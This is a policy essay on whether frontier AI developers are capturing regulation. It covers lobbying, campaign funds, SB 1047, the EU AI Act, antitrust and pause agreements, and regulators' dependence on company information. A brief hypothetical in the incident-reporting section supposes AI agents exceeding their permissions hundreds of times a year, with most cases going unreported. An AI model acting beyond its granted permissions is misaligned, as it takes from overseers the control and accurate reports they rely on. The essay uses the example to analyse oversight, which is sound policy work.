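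The rest of the evidence is about the companies' interests. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they made their appeals, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow. That is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules alone, but it is weak evidence of his motive, because any leading company that asked for any rule would be in the same position.

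Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) suggests a better test, based on who bears the burden. Anthropic alone promised to let in outside evaluators, which requires it to spend money and give up secrecy. Common standards and limits on the speed of development bind its competitors too, so asking for them is less of a sacrifice. The promise has turned out to be worth somewhat less than it first seemed. In December, the AI commentator thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers were admitting evaluators without giving them the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

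A company that simply wanted expensive rules for everyone would have supported most of the proposed rules, but OpenAI did not. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California's governor to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or international ones. By September 2026, OpenAI had backed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane admitted that it was now endorsing some bills it had previously declined to support, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

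This history rules out only the crudest version of the accusation. A company that wanted to hurt its rivals would support only the rules that burden them more than itself, and a company that sincerely wanted good rules might make the same choices. OpenAI also did not always make the same case in public. On the day Lehane backed mandatory audits in Washington, Altman told a conference in San Francisco that AI companies would pace themselves safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

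The exemptions are harder to reconcile with a plan to shut out small competitors, because a company with that plan would be giving up most of what it wanted. It might still accept an exemption to get a bill passed, since, as Stigler noticed, small firms do better in politics than in the market. We would then expect it to lobby later for a lower threshold, but Amodei says Anthropic has argued for a higher one.

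Critics also noticed that Amodei's September essay did not discuss legal liability. The Townhall column, which its author says Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, argued that Amodei preferred audits because they are a fixed cost, while liability grows with the harm a product does. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. This answers the complaint in principle, but his position would be tested only if a bill offered developers such a shield and Anthropic had to decide whether to oppose it.

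Lehane openly gives another commercial reason for developers to want rules. He calls strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for widespread adoption, because people won't use a technology they don't trust. A rule that made customers less afraid would be good for OpenAI's business even if it let in new competitors. A company could ask Congress for the same rules because it fears a catastrophe, wants customers to trust it or wants fewer rivals. One executive could easily have all three motives, and so be both the bootlegger and the Baptist in Yandle's terms.

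There is also little regulation so far that this motive could explain. Congress has not passed the national rules that either company requested, and Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires a policy outcome. Anthropic did support SB 53, which became law, but the law's revenue threshold makes it a poor example of regulation that shuts out small companies. The companies certainly have an incentive to keep competitors out, and a badly drafted law could do so, but nobody has shown that this is what they are trying to do.

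### May competitors agree to slow down?

The cartel charge is better supported in one respect, because Amodei did ask for permission to coordinate with his competitors. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Whether he needs a waiver depends on what the companies intend to discuss.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements under the rule of reason. But they condemn certain kinds without hearing the justification, including bare agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, more than two months before Amodei's essay, that an agreement to stop developing models looks very much like a bare agreement to limit output.

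The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is designed. A company that pauses by itself, even under public pressure, faces little risk because it has not agreed to anything. If each developer separately signs a contract with the same auditor, which tells them all to pause when one model fails a test, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement between developers, though it still lets one company's failure restrict another's output. A formal agreement with notification, verification and penalties for cheating would be the most effective safety measure but the hardest to defend in court, because each of those features helps prove that an agreement exists.

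Safety may not work as a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the problem. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the feared harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. However, few company lawyers would want to test this, because losing would mean paying triple damages.

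There is also a serious case that AI companies want regulation to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He spoke for himself and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The same article quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, who objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but his company is the kind of competitor that the rules would allegedly keep out.

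Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the two federal antitrust agencies under President Biden, also see no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, agrees and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 government statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks as a possible model. OpenAI says its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a waiver.

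Much of this disagreement goes away if sharing information about dangers is treated separately from agreeing on how fast to build. Existing law already seems to let companies share such information, which is what OpenAI describes and Kanter defends. The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases. Amodei's proposal includes limits on pace, so his legal worry is not a pretext, whatever the merits of the proposal.

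The economic suspicion is also reasonable. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the leaders cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. If three developers each spent $10 billion a year on training only because the other two did, an agreement to spend $6 billion each would save each of them $4 billion and leave customers with weaker models than competition would have given them. The public would gain only if the slower pace prevented enough harm to make up for that loss.

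Such a cartel lasts only until an outsider catches up. Amodei said in August that his preferred form of pacing would hold back the best models and leave trailing companies unrestricted, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true only if he meant the leaders' advantage over one another. If he also meant their lead over everyone else, something would have to slow the trailing companies down, and the plan would begin to resemble the one Sacks describes.

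A law could remove the need for private agreement. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed a specified danger threshold, they would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants any waiver to be narrow, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a still narrower bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, it would protect companies that share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Companies that agreed on how fast to train would face the same risk as they do now.

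## Lobbying for weak rules or no rules

A company can also use its influence to weaken a rule or stop one from passing. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture when it harms the public. In such cases, organised firms make regulation less strict, or less costly to themselves, than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. They may weaken the text of a law or the way an agency applies it, or get the agency to penalise firms less often. Officials can also weaken regulation by changing which regulators have authority over a firm. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that the national lenders they supervised did not have to follow state mortgage laws, although the states had not repealed them.

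Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that industries now press for less regulation considerably more often than for more. Companies can also agree more easily on less regulation, because nearly all of them gain from lower compliance costs. A barrier that protects the leading AI developers splits the industry because it hurts the smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, and most worried that capture would produce weak AI rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three thought that developers weren't yet making enough money from AI to care about keeping rivals out, an argument that is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares. Another thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions.

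The weak rules they had in mind included exemptions written for particular companies, and laws that apply to the businesses using a model but not to the developer that trained it. None of the 17 worked for a developer, and most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, when there was hardly any such policy.

Carpenter and Moss caution that deregulation by elected politicians fits their definition of capture less well than deregulation inside an agency, because voters can approve or punish it. A defeated bill is therefore weaker evidence of capture than an agency that quietly stops enforcing a law. This affects most of the cases below, since almost every contest over frontier AI so far has taken place in a legislature or a governor's office.

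### What the companies spend on lobbying

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. Anthropic first registered in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, and all three set records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline's $7.5 million is a watchdog group's figure, but the three filings total $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying statute's.

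Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than newer AI companies. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

The filings name the subjects and bills a company lobbied on but, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, they don't show whether the company wanted a bill to pass. OpenAI's subjects in the third quarter included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information. Anthropic's included chip exports, children's safety online and the electricity costs of data centres. Some of the lobbying is for government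 help rather than weaker rules. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the lobbying as aimed equally at deterring regulation and at winning government support.

Federal lobbying totals also leave out lobbying in the states. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois, according to Fortune (2026).

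Companies also lobby through trade associations, which can oppose a rule while their members publicly welcome regulation. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other interviewees said the largest members have the most control over an association's position, which officials may mistake for an industry consensus.

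Companies have far more people lobbying on AI than anyone else. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77% of the meetings on AI registered by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. These figures measure access, but officials who hear mostly from one side can still disagree with it.

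### Two campaign funds with opposite aims

Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and favours light federal regulation. Its main donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

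The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. By summer its main fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit campaigning for AI safeguards, told reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim is hard to reconcile with the election figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which put Public First's spending above $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more.

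The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, and he lost to Micah Lasher. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but money alone can't explain the result, because Public First had spent $15 million on his behalf. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry's super PAC.

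Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won their seats, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's high win rate is weak evidence of influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A fund that backed 40 candidates who each already had a 95% chance of winning, and eight who each had a 50% chance, should expect 42 winners even if its money had no effect. Leading the Future's clearest failure was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in a heavily Republican state.

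Winning candidates don't always support the policies their backers want, either. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Donors might still get meetings that others don't, which would matter later and is much harder to measure.

### Europe: a partial defeat, then a delay

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. When lawmakers began adding such rules in 2022, companies resisted. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding duties for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

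Wei and colleagues' interviewees described two narrower requests from industry, one for a broad exemption for open-source models and one for a higher computing threshold for the strictest duties. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the French developer Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral.

The final Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, sets binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Companies therefore lost on the main question. They did better on open-source models, which are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are among the most powerful. That exemption helps Mistral, but also universities and small firms, so Mistral's benefit alone does not show that the public lost. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which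 companies helped to draft.

Industry then lobbied to delay the rules, and in July 2025 the heads of several dozen large European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, whose AI provisions took effect in July 2026. These provisions delayed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028.

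Birhane, Angius and colleagues say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the Act. Delay also had a practical reason, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The omnibus left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Companies that sell hiring software or medical devices gained more from it than frontier developers did, at least as developers.

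### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the bill that alarmed Dean Ball. It would have required developers of the models it covered to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Washington. Anthropic offered its support if Senator Scott Wiener changed the bill. It wanted the state to sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, rather than penalise bad safety practices in advance, and it opposed creating a new regulator. In August 2024 Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests, including these two in large part, and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

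Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered models based only on their size and cost, and so might give the public false confidence while smaller models did harm in risky settings. Taken at face value, this is an argument for covering more models, which the companies opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, so the opponents had gained both a delay and a lighter law, with no audit requirement and no duty to be able to shut a model down.

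Newsom's veto of SB 1047 looks like corrosive capture, but it is hard to show that the companies caused it. Newsom also heard objections from members of Congress and academics, and a governor has his own reasons to protect his state's largest industry. He heard from supporters too, including employees of AI companies. The evidence of company influence is much stronger for the August amendments, because anyone can compare Anthropic's letter with the changes, and Wiener openly said he had accepted the company's proposals. It is unclear whether those amendments did harm. Allowing lawsuits only after a disaster deters carelessness less well, but the changes may also have helped the bill pass.

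### Removing state laws all at once

Companies that can't stop state laws one by one can ask the federal government to override all of them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill that passed by one vote. The Senate voted on the moratorium separately on 1 July and removed it, 99 to 1.

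The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. The industry was divided, since Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium. Still, the proposal had survived as one item in a budget bill and failed as soon as senators had to vote on it separately.

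The executive order of December 2025 gave its supporters part of what they had lost. It created the task force to sue states and, as Broadband Breakfast explains, denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money in a federal internet access programme. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, though Birhane and colleagues describe this one as banning state AI regulation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

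The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. After the bill passed, CCIA wrote to Governor Ned Lamont to ask for a veto, warning of fragmented regulation. Lamont signed the bill.

The FRONTIER Act brought the industry closest to the preemption it wanted. The original bill banned new state duties, which lawyers call ceiling preemption because no state could set stricter rules than the federal one. Representative Trahan's rewrite, which she summarised on 19 November, switches to floor preemption and overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required incident reports within ten days, ceiling preemption would override a state law requiring them within three days, while floor preemption would leave it in force.

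At the end of November, the rewrite was not yet a final loss for the industry, because Trahan had not released the full text and the House had not voted on either version. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that improves itself. Companies would get more federal duties without the uniformity that was supposed to make up for them.

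### The case for one national standard

The companies' argument is worth considering on its merits, because influence is capture only if the outcome is bad for the public. A developer generally sells the same model in all 50 states. If one state demands a safety feature, the developer will probably build it for everyone, and a legislature that most Americans never voted for ends up setting national policy. Differences between state laws can also waste effort. During an emergency, engineers might have to file three reports, each using a different definition of an incident.

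CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The total depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Very few state laws deal with frontier models, so the count is a better measure of the burden on businesses that use AI than of the burden on companies that train it.

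Whether preemption serves the public also depends on what replaces the state laws. A national rule as strict as California's could cut duplicated paperwork with little loss of safety. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a comprehensive federal one.

The argument about China is stronger against rules that slow development than against rules that require companies to report accidents. The industry also applies it unevenly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. This inconsistency partly reflects the different interests of Nvidia and the frontier developers, but officials still hear one part of the industry warn that falling behind China is dangerous while another argues that selling chips to China is safe enough.

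Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 news articles and found that the most common justifications for what they consider capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it harms the national interest. They say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. A self-serving argument can also be correct, and counting how often companies use it does not show whether it is.

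### How far money explains the results

Companies have done best when they needed a delay or a veto, and worst when a proposal that openly favoured them came to a vote. They got the SB 1047 veto and the European delay but not the moratorium. Connecticut is an exception, because they asked for a veto there and didn't get it. The legislative process can explain this pattern without assuming that companies bought influence. A federal bill must pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, so an opponent needs to succeed only once. The industry loses this advantage when it seeks preemption, because it then needs Congress to pass a bill.

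The spending records add little evidence that lobbying works, because a company facing a strict bill hires more lobbyists and might spend the most in the year it loses. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that big spenders have been rewarded with friendlier federal policies, including on data centres and chip sales to China. The timing is consistent with lobbying having worked, but the administration also had its own reasons to favour the industry. On chip sales, Huang's close relationship with Trump may have mattered more than any lobbying Nvidia disclosed.

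Disclosed lobbying spending can show that companies tried to influence policy, and roughly how hard, but not how much they affected the outcome, because bills die for many reasons and legislators seldom record which one was decisive. A better test would compare similar bills where companies lobbied hard and where they didn't, or match a company's requests with changes in a bill's text, as with SB 1047.

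### What the midterms change

The November results weakened the industry's position in Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, won House seats with Public First's help. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear those voters more than they fear pro-AI spending.

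From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if they all voted together. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A spokesman for Leading the Future also pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

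Companies may therefore still be able to block federal rules, but doing so leaves state laws in force. Democrats will also control the governorship and legislature in six more states, which may produce more laws of the kind that CCIA fought in Connecticut. More state laws would make a single national standard more valuable to the companies, and they might accept audits or incident reporting in exchange for one. Trahan's floor gives them little reason to make that trade, because the stricter state laws would remain.

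## Dependence on the companies' information

Even if Congress required audits and incident reports, officials would still have to check whether developers were complying, and the companies hold most of the information needed to do so. Information capture, which doesn't require a corrupt official, happens when an industry gains influence over regulators by supplying or selecting the information they rely on, or by overwhelming them with it.

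### The price of an official's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version published 1991) sets out the best-known model of the corrupt version, which has a firm, an agency and Congress.

1. The firm is a monopoly whose costs the government pays. Its technology is either cheap or expensive, and only the firm knows which. If it is cheap, the firm can pretend otherwise, put less effort into cutting costs and profit from the difference.
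2. Congress lacks the time and expertise to investigate, so it relies on the agency, which either finds proof of the firm's true costs or finds nothing.
3. Congress decides in advance what it will pay the agency for each possible report, and how it will treat the firm after each one.
4. The firm can then offer the agency favours for hiding proof that its technology is cheap. It has no reason to hide proof that the technology is expensive.
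5. The agency reports. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof by telling Congress that it found nothing.

Laffont and Tirole note that cash bribes are possible but uncommon. Firms can offer other favours, such as a future job, friendship, refraining from public criticism, or campaign money for a politician with power over the agency. All of these are worth less to the official than they cost the firm, because an official would usually prefer the money to the dinner it paid for, and both sides may risk prosecution.

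Suppose an official at an AI regulator finds a dangerous test result, and reporting it would delay a launch and cost the developer $100 million. Each dollar the developer spends on favours is worth only 2 cents to the official, so spending the full $100 million would give her a benefit worth $2 million. If reporting is worth at least that much to her, in pay, promotion or a clear conscience, the developer can't profitably buy her silence.

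In the original model the firm hides low costs rather than danger, but the same reasoning applies because in both cases the firm loses money if the truth comes out. The calculation also suggests that Congress can either raise the reward for reporting or use one of three other remedies to reduce the reward it needs to offer.

| Change | Calculation | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million × 2 cents per dollar | $2 million |
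| A bad result costs the developer only $20 million | $20 million × 2 cents | $400,000 |
| Favours are worth half a cent on the dollar | $100 million × 0.5 cents | $500,000 |
| An independent tester has an 80% chance of finding and reporting the same result | 20% of $100 million × 2 cents | $400,000 |
| All three changes | 20% of $20 million × 0.5 cents | $20,000 |

The effects of the changes multiply, so several modest changes can work better than one drastic one. A $20,000 bonus is also much more plausible in a civil service than a $2 million one.

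Each remedy has a drawback. In the model, rewarding reports is safe because the agency can't invent proof. AI test results are more open to interpretation, since one expert may see danger where another sees a glitch, and an official who earns a bonus for alarming reports may start to see danger more often. Shortening the delay would lower the stake and reduce the temptation, but it would also weaken the rule. A regulator might do better to test months before the planned launch, when a delay costs less, although the AI model could change in the meantime.

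Banning regulators from later jobs in the industry makes it harder for companies to pass them favours, but Laffont and Tirole cite the objection that such bans have significant drawbacks where industry expertise is scarce. It is scarce in AI. They also accept that outside groups can help by gathering information and checking on the agency.

In the model's solution, nobody pays a bribe. Congress offers the regulator just enough to report honestly and makes it less profitable for a firm to pose as high-cost, which gives firms with genuinely high costs less reason to reduce them. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, because the larger effect is on the rules that legislators write to prevent it. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, since the firm has done nothing, but the threat of collusion still leaves the public worse off.

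The model also predicts which groups have influence. A group can only pay the agency to withhold information, so it has power only if it gains from Congress's ignorance. Consumers who want more of the product prefer disclosure, which an honest agency provides anyway. People who suffer from the firm's pollution may prefer that the agency stay silent, because in the model a poorly informed Congress orders less production from a high-cost firm. By the same logic, campaigners who want fewer AI releases could gain if an official hid proof that an AI system was safe. Laffont and Tirole find that pressures from opposing groups can add up instead of cancelling out.

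They admit that treating Congress as benevolent is an oversimplification. A legislature that has taken campaign money from the industry may not want to reward officials for reporting bad news about it.

### Ten tests out of twenty

Rewards for reporting don't help an official who has found nothing to report. Suppose a developer runs twenty safety tests on a new model, which passes sixteen and fails four, and sends the regulator ten genuine passes. If the regulator knew about the other ten tests, it could ask for the results or assume they were bad, and a developer that expected this would probably hand over everything. But the regulator doesn't know there were twenty tests, so the model appears to have a perfect record.

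Choosing which test results to report after seeing them makes a large difference. If a model has a one-in-five chance of failing each test, it would pass all ten tests in a set chosen in advance only about 11% of the time. A developer that ran twenty tests and then chose which ten to report could show ten passes more than 99.9% of the time.

The developer may select results without trying to deceive anyone. Engineers tend to look harder for faults in a test that the model failed than in one it passed, so they discard more of the failures. A duty to list the tests before running them would catch both deliberate and unintentional selection, which a ban on false statements would not. Medical researchers already register drug trials in advance for much the same reason.

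### Too much information

A company can also give a regulator too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term "information capture" specifically for this problem, and takes most of her examples from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An American agency writing a rule must consider everything people submit. Appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs and even the font size, but agencies have no such limits on submissions, and the burden of reading falls on officials rather than the sender. A well-funded company can therefore send letters, memos, technical appendices and petitions for as long as the process lasts, and threaten to sue at the end.

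Suppose the record on a rule is 5,000 pages long and a careful reader covers 30 pages an hour. A trade association with 20 people sharing the work can read it in a little over eight hours, while a charity with one analyst needs more than four weeks. As the dispute becomes more technical, the charity also finds it harder to explain to donors why it matters. Wagner argues that such groups drop out, and the agency then loses the opponents who would have shown it which of the industry's points were trivial or wrong. Officials who are short of time may even be relieved when the industry drafts the text.

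Wagner stresses that this can happen even to officials who are determined to resist, and even when the companies don't mean to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it would exclude the accidental cases, though the resulting rule might be just as skewed. Language models could reduce the burden on officials by summarising long submissions, but they also make long submissions easier to write.

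### Industries that only insiders understand

A regulator may depend on a company even when the information the company sends is honest and manageable in volume. The political scientist Nolan McCarty examines this case in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm in a field so complex that the firm holds most of the knowledge about what each policy would do. The agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.

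Under California's transparency law for frontier AI, developers write their own safety frameworks and officials can see whether the developers follow them. An agency in this position learns only about the dangers the company chose to look for.

One way to reduce this dependence is to make the industry simpler. McCarty's earlier chapter on financial reform, *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, describes reformers who responded to the crisis of 2007 by proposing to break up large banks, separate investment banking from commercial banking and limit the kinds of products that banks could sell. Rules like these require less knowledge from a regulator. A limit on the computation used to train a model would have the same advantage, since a number is easier to check than an argument that a model is safe. But it would be cruder, and officials would still need the developer's records to verify compliance.

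Another way is to build up other experts, and Moss and Carpenter list McCarty among the contributors who recommend cultivating diverse, independent ones.

*Law Proofing the Future* concludes instead that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to courts applying general law, such as negligence law, because legislatures and agencies can't gather the information they would need to write good rules for a fast-moving technology. Courts do have the advantage that the parties to a lawsuit can force each other to hand over documents. But this usually happens after somebody has been hurt, and a victim who doesn't know that a company's model caused the harm won't sue. Leaving AI unregulated in the meantime doesn't make officials or the public less dependent on what developers choose to say.

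Regulators can learn from companies without being captured by them. *Beyond regulatory capture*, which covers industries such as oil, aviation and nuclear power, accepts that the necessary expertise often exists only inside the industry. But it argues that talk of capture has limited our understanding of expertise.

### What officials can find out about frontier AI

| Information | Who has it | What officials can obtain in December 2026 |
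|---|---|---|
| Models before release | The developer | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models on its own authority; American and British government testers depend on the developer's cooperation |
| Computing used in training | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations |
| Internal test results | The developer, and any outside evaluator it admits | The AI Office can demand documents; California's law requires summaries |
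| Incident records | The developer, and sometimes the victims | Reports of serious incidents in the EU and of critical incidents in California |

The European AI Office's power to demand every test result is the best answer to the problem of the twenty tests, because officials can use it without knowing how many tests there were. It works only if the Office uses it and has staff who can recognise a gap in what they receive. The American testing centre, CAISI, has no such power.

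California's law gives officials less information. With each new model, a developer must publish a summary of its conclusions about catastrophic risk, which may leave out the discarded tests. The law does protect certain employees who report dangers. In the terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, this means that the people most likely to know about the ten discarded tests lose less by being honest.

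Incident reporting has a different weakness, because a company can report only what it notices. As passed in 2025, the California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a developer's AI agents exceed their permissions 200 times in a year. Its monitoring catches 120 of these cases, and its lawyers decide that three of them meet the legal definition, so the developer reports three. If it improves its monitoring the next year and reports six, it will look twice as dangerous as before, and worse than a competitor that hardly monitors. Officials can't interpret the count unless they know how thoroughly each company monitors its systems.

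The information gap narrows once a model is public. Anyone with an account can then probe it, and researchers can examine an open-weight model in much more detail. Officials depend on the companies most before release, and for models that a developer uses only internally. Outside researchers also face limits. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite earlier work arguing that control over the data and computing power needed for research is concentrated in AI companies, and that these companies also fund academic research.

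### What companies write in public comments

Some of the information companies give American officials is public. Agencies generally must invite written comments before issuing a rule, and they often request information in the same way when no rule is planned. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of the evidence in these comments. They wanted to know whether businesses use them to overwhelm officials with technical material.

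The researchers searched the federal government's official journal for notices about AI and kept 40 dockets, the files in which an agency collects comments on a proposal or question. The dockets came from ten agencies, and each had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates, mass-campaign letters and unreadable files. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

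A language model extracted the sources cited in each comment. On hand-annotated comments, it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false citations. The researchers then compared the number of sources per comment, adjusting for its length, the organisation that wrote it and the docket.

| Author of the comment | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length | Approximate number in a comment of typical length |
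|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The four groups of organisations other than businesses cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and the differences among these four groups were not statistically significant. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and cited 83% fewer research articles and 94% fewer legal sources than websites.

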